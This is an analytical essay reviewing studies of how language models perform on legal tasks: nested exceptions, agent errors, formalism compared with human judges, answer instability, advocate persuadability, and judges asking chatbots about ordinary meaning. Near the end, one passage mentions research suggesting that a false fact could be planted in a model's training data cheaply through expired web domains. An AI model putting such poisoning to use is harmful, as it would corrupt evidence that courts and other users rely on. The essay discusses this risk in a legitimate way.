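
Legal rules often have exceptions, and some of those exceptions have exceptions. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tests whether models can follow such chains. One test uses an invented law on spacecraft crews. The basic rule is that a crew member must be ready to fly, which means having at least 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, except on orbital missions. Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is exempt on any mission, whatever their age.

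Someone therefore satisfies the rule if they are ready to fly (F), are 60 or over (A) on a mission that isn't orbital (¬O), or have 1,000 hours (V). In logical notation, the condition is F ∨ (A ∧ ¬O) ∨ V. The first two applicants below come from the test, and the other two show how the age exemption works.

| Applicant | 500 hours and a licence? | Age exemption? | 1,000 hours? | Satisfies the rule? |
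|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 25, 1,500 hours, no licence, suborbital | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Aged 60, 999 hours, licence, orbital | Yes | No, because the mission is orbital | No | Yes |
| Aged 62, 700 hours, no licence, suborbital | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Aged 62, 700 hours, no licence, orbital | No | No, because the mission is orbital | No | No |

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected the 25-year-old in two of three attempts and the 60-year-old with a licence in all three. GPT-5.4 accepted both every time. Across 68 applicants, GPT-5.4 made no mistakes and Claude Opus 4.6 made seven. When the researchers gave Claude those seven cases ten more times each, it got none of the 70 attempts right, so asking it repeatedly and taking the majority answer would not have corrected these mistakes.

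All seven mistakes were wrongful rejections. Exceptions exist for people who can't meet the ordinary requirement, so a model that overlooks them harms those people. In the speeding case, the equivalent mistake would be to consider only that the woman was driving at 48. The researchers also tried a more detailed prompt, instructing the model to consider each exemption separately. Wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but the model now accepted 20 people it should have rejected, and its accuracy dropped from 90% to 65%.

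Most of these failures soon disappeared. When the researchers repeated the test in April with the same instructions and model name, Claude Opus 4.6 got 67 of the 68 cases right. The newer Claude Opus 4.7 got all of them right, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 correct to 60. The researchers then wrote 20 harder cases about construction insurance. GPT-5.4 got all 20 right when set to reason briefly first, and 19 on its default setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also got 19, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 18.

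So a chain of three exceptions isn't a fixed limit on what models can do, and the latest models are newer than any in this study. The change between March and April is the more lasting concern, because a court might test and approve a model in March, then find a month later that the product of the same name behaves differently. The change could be an improvement, but the court would want to know if the model had got worse.

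Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, which is developing a competing approach in which a language model translates the law into formal rules and conventional software then applies them the same way every time. Their system scored 100% on both the spacecraft and the insurance cases. The expected answers came from the same formal rules, so the score shows that the software applies its rules consistently, but not that the rules match the law. A non-lawyer wrote the insurance cases, and no insurance professional has checked the answers.

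### Right answers with wrong reasons

The tests so far grade a model's answer to a question. Many legal products now work as agents, in which the model plans a series of steps, searches for material and uses what it finds in later steps. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of models and agent software on 3,414 questions about Chinese law and checked the full record of each attempt for 27 types of error. Nineteen concern the law itself, such as a statute that doesn't exist, an omitted exception or a wrong deadline. The other eight concern how the agent works, such as skipping a step or misreading a search result.

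The combination with the fewest faulty attempts used Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 89% of its attempts still contained at least one error. That figure exaggerates the problem, because the chance of finding an error rises with the number of checks. If each of the nineteen legal checks had an independent 10% chance of finding an error, about 86% of attempts would fail at least one. A more informative measure is the share of error types that could have occurred and did. For the same combination, that share was still high, at about 28% for errors of law and 25% for errors in the agent's work.

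The researchers also found errors in attempts that answered objective questions correctly. On average, 68% of these attempts contained an error of law in the reasoning, and 37% contained an error in how the agent worked. The second figure varied widely. It was 8% or 11% for GPT-5.4, depending on the agent software, and reached 85% for a small open model. The rate of legal errors varied much less, staying between 61% and 78% for every combination of model and software. Better models and software seem to have reduced errors in how agents work without making their legal reasoning much sounder.

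Some errors tend to occur together. Attempts with a mistake about a time limit were nearly three times as likely as chance would predict to also have one about which remedy was available. An agent that gets an appeal deadline wrong may then recommend an appeal that is no longer possible. Counting the errors separately would miss that the second mistake follows from the first and makes the advice worse.

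These rates don't describe everyday legal work. For the questions with fixed answers, the researchers kept only those that six other models had failed on all four attempts. A language model did the grading, using checklists that Claude drafted and legal experts corrected. Three of the 18 agents were the research group's own. No lawyers took the test, so nobody knows how many errors a grader using the same checklists would find in a lawyer's notes. A lawyer who reaches the right answer after a false start has usually corrected the mistake, and it isn't clear that the grading always allowed for such corrections.

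The Japanese exam essays point to a similar weakness, though in much older models. Seven law faculty members each graded the answers in one subject, and the average score was 25.6 out of 100. In the real exam, a score below 25 means immediate failure. The graders rated 10 of the 189 answers as good and none as excellent. Current models would almost certainly do better, and Choi and colleagues did not have human essays graded for comparison, so these scores are now weak evidence of how models compare with candidates.

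Giving the models the relevant statutes improved their citations more than their reasoning. For Claude 3 Opus, the share of false references fell from 17.6% to 5.1%, and the average score rose from 30.4 to 37.1. Across the three models, however, graders criticized weak application of the law to the facts in 31% of the answers they commented on without the statutes and 28% with them. LexAgentHallu also found many errors of law in newer models that could search, which suggests that the problem is not limited to older models.

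### Which work models now do as well as lawyers

In direct comparisons, models now match or outperform lawyers at answering self-contained research questions about American law, especially those involving a single jurisdiction, and at explaining basic contract doctrine to students. Both comparisons used AI products from 2025, so the advantage is probably larger today. Models also classify contract clauses accurately and cost very little to use for this, but *LegalBench* doesn't include a score for lawyers, so it can't show who does it better.

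Readers can't spot most of the remaining errors from the answer alone. A model may misdescribe a real case, combine the laws of several states incorrectly, or reach the right result through a mistake that would matter if the facts were slightly different. Models still invent cases, but a database search exposes most of these in minutes.

As models invent fewer cases, quick checks of every citation will find fewer problems, so a lawyer would do better to spend some of that time reading the decisions that matter most to her argument. The driver's lawyer would check whether a court that accepted the defence of necessity did so on facts like her client's, including whether an ambulance could have come in time.

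## Whether following the rules is the same as judging well

Checking every authority won't settle a case in which the letter of the law conflicts with a fair result. Suppose the driver panicked and never thought of calling an ambulance, which could have reached the bleeding neighbour in time. Her defence of necessity probably fails, because she had a lawful alternative. One judge would uphold the fine, while another might think she deserved better and look for a way to cancel it. Lawyers call the first judge's approach formalism, which means deciding by the letter of the law, without regard to sympathy or the fairness of the result. In experiments, models have been more formalist than judges, and people disagree about whether that makes them better at judging.

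### A war-crimes appeal

The first comparison reused an experiment from before chatbots. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 31 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a slightly altered version of a real appeal from an international war-crimes tribunal. Each judge read one of four versions, in which the defendant came across as either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision either fitted or conflicted with a precedent, an earlier ruling on the same point of law. The precedent had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45% between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's character.

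Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same appeal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and got the opposite result. The precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, had compared the 31 judges with 91 students from elite American law schools and found that the students, like GPT-4o, followed the law and ignored sympathy.

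Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and told it to consider sympathy. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary drafted by the model Claude at their request and then lightly edited by them, reports that GPT-4o would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and dismiss them as legally irrelevant. Claude's draft suggested that such a model could be valuable where strict application of the rules is desirable. Posner and Saran added in brackets that they doubted there were many such cases.

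The appeal had no official right answer. Posner and Saran write that the model followed the law more accurately than the judges, meaning that its decisions followed the precedent. But Spamann and Klöhn had deliberately chosen a weak precedent, so a judge who gave it little weight was not necessarily making a mistake, and GPT-4o may have given it too much. The effect of sympathy is harder to excuse, because the traits that made one defendant more likeable were irrelevant to the legal question.

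Thirty-one judges is also a small sample, and only about fifteen read about each defendant. A larger study makes the weak effect of precedent harder to dismiss as chance. In *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann et al. (2021) gave an international criminal appeal to 299 judges from seven countries, including China, France and the United States. They could barely detect an effect of precedent, and estimated that it was smaller than the effects of the defendant's irrelevant traits and of a suggested sentence length.

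### A car accident and two states' laws

*Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran's follow-up, uses a problem with a clearer answer. The judge must decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applies to a lawsuit over a car accident. The choice affects how much the injured person can recover, because one of the two states caps damages. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) had given the same problem to 61 federal judges, who each had 50 minutes.

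The correct answer depends on where the court sits. A Wyoming court has to follow a rule and apply the law of the place where the accident happened. A South Dakota court has to follow a standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. If the accident happened in Kansas but both parties lived in Nebraska, the Wyoming court should apply Kansas law and the South Dakota court should apply Nebraska law. Klerman and Spamann varied the court, the place of the accident and which party was more sympathetic, which made eight versions.

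GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct state every time. The judges as a group did so in 52% of cases, hardly better than the 50% expected by chance. They did better under the rule, where Klerman and Spamann report that about 77% followed the law, than under the standard, where fewer than half did.

The judges' decisions still showed patterns, however. Klerman and Spamann report some bias towards the person suing, sympathetic or not, in their summary in Lutzi (2023), *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought, by Holger Spamann & Daniel M. Klerman*. Judges who were supposed to apply South Dakota's standard also tended to apply the law of the accident's location, as Wyoming's older rule requires. Klerman and Spamann add in the 2021 working paper that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap.

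Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, as the original study did. They acknowledge that under a standard, a judge who departs from the obvious reading may be using discretion the standard gives her. Such discretion can't explain the results in Wyoming, where a plain rule applied and nearly a quarter of decisions were still wrong.

The comparison probably makes judges look worse than they are in court. Federal judges have clerks who research technical questions like this one, and no appeals court would have reviewed their decisions in the experiment. The model may also have had an advantage, because the original study was published years before GPT-5's release and could have been in its training text. GPT-5's perfect score covers only eight versions of one problem, no matter how many times it ran. The result is good evidence that recent models can apply a clear choice-of-law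 rule, which is a useful skill but a small part of judging.

### Fallible judges or wise ones

A *Washington Post* column, excerpted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, says the first experiment could mean either that judges are fallible or that they have a wisdom the model lacks. Posner and Saran favour the second reading. They argue, in a passage that the federal bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton (2025) quotes, that judges' apparent weakness is a strength because they can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome. They also point out that GPT-4o decided like the students, and conclude that it must be a worse judge than the professionals unless students are better judges than professionals are.

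That conclusion doesn't follow, because students could be worse than judges at assessing witnesses or running a trial but better at applying a precedent they have just read. Spamann and Klöhn, writing about the same 31 judges, describe the effect of sympathy as bias.

The judges' written reasons also count against the view that they depart from the law out of good judgment. A judge who knowingly bends a rule to avoid injustice can say so, and a higher court can then decide whether she was right. If the judges in the war-crimes appeal were exercising mercy, they didn't say so, and may not have noticed. In the car-accident problem, the judges didn't even respond to sympathy. Awarding full compensation despite a cap might reflect a considered view that caps are unfair, but applying Wyoming's rule in South Dakota looks more like habit. The experiments show that judges often depart from the law,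 but give little reason to think they do so in the right cases.

There is a better defence of judicial discretion, and it starts from cases that the rules don't settle. Eric Alston and William Lehr, in a paper described in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026), identify three kinds:

- Novelty: social or technological change produces facts that the law was not designed for, such as a self-driving car that speeds to hospital on its passenger's orders.
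- Imprecision: everyone agrees on the facts, but the legal standard doesn't determine the result. Two judges could accept that the driver was doing 48 and still disagree about whether that was reasonable.
- Incommensurability: the judge must weigh things that have no common measure, such as the neighbour's chance of survival and the danger to children near the school.

Alston and Lehr argue that judges have to draw on human values in these cases, and that those values are contested and keep changing. A formalist has no letter of the law to follow here. A model will still produce an answer, which has to rest on some weighting of values, even if nobody chose that weighting. Dasha Pruss and Jessie Allen object on political grounds. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Against AI Jurisprudence* (2025), they consider decisions by models illegitimate because such decisions remove the possibility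 of human discretion.

In an April 2026 lecture, Posner attributed the models' formalism to their learning law from published opinions, which contain the "official story" of how judges decide but often leave out what moved the judge. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes the lecture. For example, a model trained on the 31 judges' written reasons in the war-crimes experiment would learn that the precedent matters and the defendant's character doesn't, although the judges' decisions showed the reverse.

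Discretion also has a drawback that its defenders tend to play down. A judge who can cancel the panicking driver's fine can also cancel a fine because another driver reminds her of her son. Huq describes sentencing differences that grew sharply once federal guidelines stopped binding judges, which suggests how much results can depend on who is judging. Someone who can't afford a lawyer to present her sympathetically may do better with a strict formalist.

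### Told to follow the law, or to do justice

The Posner and Saran experiments can't show whether models are unable to take fairness into account or can do so but answer as if a judge shouldn't. Katz and Zamir (2026) tested this more directly in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*. Their six experiments collected about 50,000 decisions on short written cases in which legal rules and justice favored different outcomes. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the human participants were laypeople and legal professionals, including judges.

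When Katz and Zamir told the models to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasons. When told to decide justly, they disregarded the legal rules. People balanced law and justice under either instruction. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents changed people's decisions but had little effect on the models. Telling the models to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what a judge would decide, made them somewhat less rigid, though still far more rigid than people.

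So the models' formalism seems to depend heavily on the instruction. A model that ignores the rules when told to do justice has no fixed tendency to follow the letter of the law. In these experiments, the models did not determine how much weight each consideration should get, which is often a judge's main task in a hard case. If a court used such a model for speeding fines, whoever wrote the instruction would decide much of the panicking driver's case in advance.

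A better instruction might fix some of this. A court could sensibly use a formalist model by telling it to apply the traffic code but flag any case where the result seems harsh, then having a person decide what to do about the flagged cases. The three models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may balance better, although the more recent models were stricter in the car-accident problem.

Katz and Zamir also found that models' answers varied far less than people's, and the same seems to be true on moral questions. They regard consistency as generally a virtue in a decision-maker, since two drivers whose cases have the same facts should get the same result. But when reasonable judges disagree, their different rulings show a higher court that the question is open. A consistent model would not produce that disagreement, and any mistake it made would be repeated in every court that used it.

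### Asking the same question twenty times

Another experiment seems to show the opposite. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) repeatedly asked models the same legal question, and the models often changed their answer about which side should win.

The researchers took 500 US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge on the panel had dissented. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and changed the names so that other models wouldn't recognise it. The researchers then asked three models each question twenty times, using the settings that should make output as repeatable as possible. They called a model unstable on a question if even one of its twenty answers named a different winner.

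Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. The o1 model, which reasons at length before answering, changed its answer on 14 of the 50 questions it received, but its settings allow less control over randomness. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that small differences in how servers order and round their calculations may cause the changes. These models are all old now, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

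The definition also makes the models look more erratic than they were. If a model has a 1% chance of naming the other side each time, it has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of doing so at least once in twenty attempts. With a 5% chance each time, that rises to about 64%. GPT-4o and Gemini gave only an occasional different answer on many of the questions where they were unstable, though even a rare different answer matters to the party whose case receives it.

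A legal expert read pairs of answers in which a model had reached opposite results on the same question, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed only in the weight given to each argument. One case depended on whether a limit on commercial speech went further than necessary, and the models answered yes in some runs and no in others. Judges on a split panel can disagree in the same way, but each judge has to sign her opinion and can't take the opposite view in the next identical case.

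GPT-4o agreed with the court's majority 53.9% of the time, Claude 52.9% and Gemini 46.4%. These low figures are very weak evidence of poor judgment, because a model that always sided with the dissenting judge would score zero while agreeing with a federal appeals judge in every case.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme recall James Shull, a Virginia judge who was removed from office for deciding a child custody dispute by tossing a coin. Posner also mentioned a coin in his lecture, saying of very close cases, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." He was partly joking, and Shull's removal shows that courts don't let human judges flip coins either. Posner's preference for a human makes more sense as a point about accountability. People could find out what Shull had done and remove him, but a party who received one confident opinion from a model would not know that another run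 might have gone the other way.

### When the better advocate wins

Repeating a case leaves it unchanged, but in court the arguments vary too. Suttle and Lillis's study of persuadability measured how much this matters. The 15 split appeals came from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models argued them as advocates, and 20 models or configurations acted as judges.

Each advocate argued for a randomly chosen side, so if a judge ignored the quality of argument, any two advocates should each win about half their contests against each other. Suttle and Lillis measure the departure from this even split as persuadability, |m₁ − m₂| / 2n, where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of contests each advocate wins out of n. The score runs from 0 to 0.5. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 contests and the other wins 25, persuadability is (75 − 25) / 200, or 0.25.

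On average, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and over 90% of the time. Large commercial models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, were among the less persuadable judges, with the stronger advocate winning about 60% to 63% of contests on average. DeepSeek's chat model was the most persuadable.

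A good argument ought to help in a case that divided senior judges, so some advantage for stronger advocates is desirable. But it matters whether they won by finding better points or by presenting the same points better. To separate these, Suttle and Lillis gave the advocates the arguments that the real lawyers had used. This should have narrowed the gap if the weaker advocates had been losing because they missed the best points. For the large commercial models acting as judges, the average changed by less than two percentage points, which suggests that presentation accounted for much of the advantage. If so, a party who can pay for a better advocate, or a better model, would gain an advantage that has little to do with the merits.

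A judge may get a low score because it has analysed the case well, or because it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one and picks a side for some irrelevant reason, such as which argument came first. Suttle and Lillis found evidence of the latter in at least some models. GPT-5-nano, a small model running with minimal reasoning, had the lowest score in the contest between the strongest and weakest advocates, but that alone doesn't show it was the best judge in the study. No human judges heard the same arguments, so nobody knows whether 60% is more or less than a skilled barrister's usual advantage.

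### How the same models can be steady and unstable

GPT-4o varied little in Katz and Zamir's experiments but changed its answer on 43% of Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's questions. The findings are compatible because the two studies used different kinds of cases and measured different kinds of variation.

A made-up example shows why the kind of case matters. Suppose a model scores the considerations on each side, and chance variation in its computation shifts the result by up to one point in either direction. If a clear rule puts one side ahead by ten points, that side always wins. If it leads by only half a point, it loses about a quarter of the time, assuming every shift is equally likely. An eloquent argument worth two points for the other side would reverse the close case but not the clear one. As far as anyone knows, models don't literally keep score this way, but the example fits the results.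 Telling a model to follow the law gives the side favored by the rule a large lead, while in split appeals neither side has a large lead.

The differences among the 61 judges in the car-accident problem are also hard to compare with the differences among GPT-5's answers. Running GPT-5 repeatedly is more like asking one judge the same question twenty times than like asking 61 judges once. People may well give different answers when asked again, but these experiments didn't test that.

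A range of different models is the closer equivalent of a bench of judges, and they can disagree sharply. In Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner and Krzus (2025) asked five models whether someone should break a contract when a better offer comes along. Suppose a supplier has promised goods to one buyer, a second offers £5,000 more, and the first would lose £2,000 by buying elsewhere. The supplier could break the promise, pay the £2,000 and still be £3,000 better off. Some lawyers think this is efficient and unobjectionable, and others think promises should count for more. In the experiment, which covered 158,388 decisions, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Telling the models to act as an attorney made some more likely to recommend breaking the contract and others less likely.

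Both models were almost perfectly consistent, but they disagreed with each other, so at least one must have been consistently wrong if the question has a right answer. A court that replaced its judges with one model would remove the differences between judges, but only by choosing one view for everybody when it bought the software. The model's decisions would still be somewhat random in the closest cases, where the parties have most reason to want a considered decision.

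### Testing judgment without an answer key

Researchers cannot score answers to the disputed cases as right or wrong, because the experts who would have to write the answer key disagree. They can still test for faults that both formalists and defenders of discretion would recognise.

Any claim that AI improves judicial decisions presupposes an ideal of good judging, as Nathalie Smuha points out in a paper described in Legal Theory Blog's *Smuha on Poetic Justice and Generative AI* (2026). Her ideal draws on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and includes human virtues as well as knowledge of the law. A formalist would choose a different one. Stating the ideal before the results come in would at least stop people from calling the same behaviour wisdom in a judge and error in a model.

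Researchers should put cases with a clear legal answer in a separate set and score them for accuracy. For the disputed cases, they could write pairs that differ in one detail and have a panel agree beforehand on whether that detail should matter. In one pair, the driver either knew that an ambulance was minutes away or had no phone to call one. In another, she is either charming or rude. A good judge might decide the two cases in the first pair differently but should decide those in the second pair the same way. A model that ignored both details would be too rigid, and a judge who was influenced by both would be too easily swayed. Apart from the precedent, the war-crimes experiment varied only the defendant's traits, which should make no difference, so it could detect bias but couldn't show whether judges bend a rule when the facts justify it.

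The same test should repeat each question, reverse the order of the arguments and swap a strong advocate for a weak one. Human judges should take it too, with enough time between repetitions to forget their first answers. Testing students or the general public instead would be cheaper but misleading. *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a review of research methods, argues that only realistic experiments with real judges are likely to tell us much about real courts. A realistic test should include a clerk, a full case file and the prospect of an appeal. It should also cover many different legal problems, since a judge or a model can be good at traffic cases and bad at contracts.

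Such a test would be expensive, and the panel would not always agree on which details matter. When its members disagree, researchers can fairly require only that a decision fall within the range competent judges would defend, and that its stated reasons match what changes the outcome. The 31 judges in the war-crimes appeal would have failed the second requirement, and a model could fail it just as easily.

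## Whether models can report what ordinary people mean or find reasonable

Some disputed legal questions have answers that can be checked, because they depend on what ordinary people think. American judges usually give the words of a statute or contract their ordinary meaning, which is how ordinary speakers would understand them. Whether someone acted reasonably also depends at least partly on what ordinary people consider reasonable. Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested during a Supreme Court hearing that the most useful way to find an ordinary meaning might be to poll 100 ordinary speakers. Courts hardly ever do that, but a few judges have asked a language model. Researchers can check a model's answers by asking people the same questions.

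### A trampoline in Alabama

James Snell, a landscaper, sank a trampoline into a family's back garden. A few years later a girl hurt herself on it, and her father sued Snell. Snell's insurance covered injuries that arose from "landscaping", but the insurer refused to defend him. In the Eleventh Circuit's *James Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), three appeal judges sided with the insurer because Snell had stated in his application that he didn't install playground equipment, so they did not have to decide what "landscaping" meant. One of them, Kevin Newsom, had already spent many hours researching the word, and he wrote a separate opinion about that work.

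Dictionaries had not settled the meaning of "landscaping" for him. Some definitions required plants and others required an improvement in appearance, but he had once regraded his own garden to stop flooding and considered that landscaping. Half as a joke, he had a clerk ask ChatGPT.

Newsom came to think it was sensible to consult models about ordinary meaning. Ordinary meaning is about how people talk, and models learn from hundreds of billions of words people wrote, from novels to comment threads. A model that can predict how people use a word should therefore provide some evidence of what they mean by it. It also uses context, so it can tell a baseball bat from the animal. Asking a model costs almost nothing, whereas Newsom considered polling the public wildly impractical. He proposed models only as an aid alongside dictionaries, and warned judges not to apply a model's answer mechanically.

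Newsom conceded that people with poor internet access write less of the text that models learn from. Models can also miss regional meanings. In parts of the American South, "toboggan" means a knitted hat, but ChatGPT mentioned only the sledge.

### One word, two questions

Newsom's clerk first asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". ChatGPT defined it as altering the visible features of land for aesthetic or practical purposes, for example by planting trees or installing paths, fences and water features. Newsom then asked more directly whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping. ChatGPT answered that it can be considered part of landscaping, because it changes how the space looks and works.

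Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, gave a similar definition. But when asked whether the trampoline counted as landscaping, it said the answer depended on whether landscaping was defined broadly, as any change to the visible features of land, or narrowly, as planting and caring for vegetation. It called this a matter of opinion.

Asking for a general definition of landscaping still leaves the judge to decide how broadly to apply it. Taken literally, ChatGPT's definition would cover building a garage, which few people would call landscaping. The trampoline question gets a direct answer, but "can be considered" describes a use of the word that people would tolerate, which may not be how they would normally use it.

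A poll would also show how many people disagree, which ChatGPT's "yes" does not. If 55 out of 100 people called the trampoline landscaping, the word would be ambiguous. That could decide the case, because courts often read an ambiguous insurance policy in the customer's favour.

Newsom concluded that the general question was better, since judges themselves should apply the law to the facts. He also advised judges to try several wordings and models, and to publish the results. Other scholars have asked models to estimate what percentage of the public would call a bicycle or an ambulance a vehicle. Pruss and Allen, who oppose using models in this way, acknowledge that the estimates correlated significantly with a survey of 2,800 English speakers. The survey came out in 2020, so the models may have learned from its results.

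### Thirty definitions of "physically restrained"

Three months after *Snell*, the Eleventh Circuit (2024) decided *United States v. Deleon*. Deleon had pointed a gun at a cashier during a robbery, and federal guidelines recommend a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone. Dictionaries define the two words but not the phrase. Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same question about the phrase's ordinary meaning, ten times each. The answers varied in wording but consistently described restraint by bodily force, barriers or devices such as handcuffs.

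The variation worried him at first. He then reasoned that people answering a poll would also word their answers differently, but that those answers would share a common core, the ordinary meaning. On this view, small differences between a model's answers make it a better guide to how people speak.

Ten answers from one model show how consistent that model is, as do the repeated runs of GPT-5 on the car-accident problem. They don't show how many people would agree, so the comparison with a poll doesn't work well. Using three models helps, but less than using three independent witnesses would, because developers train the models on much of the same web text.

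The common core of the answers also didn't settle whether pointing a gun at someone is physical restraint. An extra answer from an OpenAI model, with randomness turned down, contrasted physical restraint with verbal commands and psychological tactics, a distinction that would help Deleon. One of Claude's ten answers included blocking someone's path, which a robber can do without touching anyone. Newsom thought that pointing a gun was not physical restraint, but earlier decisions bound the court, so Deleon's longer sentence stood.

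Other judges have asked models about facts. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes an animal-cruelty case in which Judge Joshua Deahl asked a model whether a dog would be harmed if shut in a car for more than an hour in 98-degree heat. He wanted to test claims about common knowledge. A correct answer would be poor evidence that a fact is common knowledge, because a model can also answer veterinary questions that most people can't.

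### Whether the answers match people's

Newsom's argument works only if exposure to a lot of ordinary language is enough to make a model a good judge of ordinary meaning. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested this with 138 short insurance disputes that more than 1,300 American English speakers had already judged, with about 30 people judging each one. In one dispute, a sculptor fills her bath with paint, the bath cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". Only 17% of people thought the policy covered the damage, but GPT-4 strongly favoured the answer that it did.

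The researchers gave each dispute to 15 models in nine wordings. Some changes were trivial, such as "no or yes" instead of "yes or no". In other wordings, the researchers asked whether the model agreed that the customer was not covered. Of the 2,070 pairings of a model with a dispute, only nine produced the same verdict under all nine wordings.

That result makes the models look worse than they were. One wording asked whether the model disagreed that the customer was not covered, which would confuse many people too. Most of the models were small and had little training beyond basic training, because the researchers wanted to test Newsom's assumption. GPT-4, the most developed of them, gave the same verdict under at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes. With the plainest wording, its probabilities predicted the majority's view in 83% of disputes, after the researchers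 used the human answers to choose the best cut-off. Always predicting "covered" would have been right in 61%.

Purushothama and colleagues consider one error in every six disputes far too many for a court. They also report a more favourable assessment by Martínez, who found that GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78% of questions taken from decided cases. Martínez concluded that GPT-4 matched the public's view at least as well as the courts had, which, if true, suggests that a judge relying on intuition would do no better.

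A follow-up to the work on GPT-4 found that the newer GPT-5 was fairly resistant to changes in wording when it reasoned before answering, but its answers still didn't correlate well with people's. A judge who tried five wordings and got the same answer each time could therefore be wrong about what the public thinks.

Carissa Chen, a Harvard economics doctoral student who is also studying law at Yale, ran a much larger test of stability. According to Harvard Law School, she put 100 questions from past disputes about textual meaning to 16 commercial models, in more than 800,000 queries. To pass her "ordinary reader test", a model must behave as a person reading the text would. A person who calls a tomato a vegetable today will probably say the same in six months, and shouldn't change their mind on hearing that red is the best colour. The models' answers changed over time and after irrelevant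 remarks like that one, and Chen concluded that they fail the test.

The effect of irrelevant remarks on a model's answers is hard to judge without giving people the same test. Irrelevant details influence people too, including the federal judges who treated a likeable defendant more leniently. Changes in a model's answers over time are a more serious problem for courts, because judges generally give a contract the meaning its words had when the parties signed it. If an answer changes because the company updated the product, the change is not evidence of how people used the word when the contract was signed.

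Chen also disagrees with Newsom about tampering. Newsom thought it almost inconceivable that anyone could secretly add enough text to affect a model trained on hundreds of billions of words, but Chen cites research by Google computer scientists suggesting that someone could plant a false fact by spending as little as $60 on expired web domains. Shifting the meaning of a common word like "landscaping" would presumably be much harder, but an obscure phrase in a valuable contract might be a realistic target.

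At a Harvard event on Chen's paper, Newsom repeated that judges shouldn't ask a model the question that decides the case. Joel Erickson, who helped Chen design the experiment, agreed that the researchers should also test more general questions about meaning, but he expected to find the same instability.

### What people find reasonable

A model might do better with reasonableness, which people judge by weighing many small cues that they can't easily explain. In *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) examined whether models' judgments show the same patterns as people's. Arbel ran each simulated judgment in a new session so that earlier answers couldn't influence it, and varied one detail at a time, such as whether a safety precaution was described as common or rare.

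Economics textbooks often treat a precaution as reasonable if it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. Suppose a shop could spend £100 on a mat that removes a 1% chance of a £20,000 injury. The expected harm is £200, so by this test the shop should buy the mat even if no other shop has one. Arbel found that people give more weight to what others do than to this calculation, and that some models do too. Across more than 10,000 simulated judgments, models also reproduced some of laypeople's views about contracts and consent.

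The models usually responded to the same considerations as people but often weighted them differently, which could easily change a verdict. A model and a jury might both consider the neighbour's bleeding and the children near the school but disagree about whether driving at 48 miles an hour was reasonable.

To compare people's answers with models', Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 500 people and 26 models to answer 25 legal questions with a number, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. They asked about half the people for a reasonable amount and the rest for an ideal one. They asked each model for a reasonable amount twenty times per question, and the models answered without explaining their reasoning.

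The models' answers had a measurably different distribution from people's on 23 of the 25 questions, though many of the differences were modest. To measure whether models tended to answer higher or lower than people, the researchers calculated the chance that a randomly chosen model answer exceeds a randomly chosen human one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means that neither group tended to answer higher. The value differed reliably from 0.5 on 19 questions, but it was at least 0.8 or at most 0.2 on only four. The table gives some of the larger gaps.

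| Question | Median, people | Median, models | Chance that the model's answer is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.66 |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks | 0.79 |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days | 0.94 |
| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% | 0.17 |
| Length of a ban on working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months | 0.78 |

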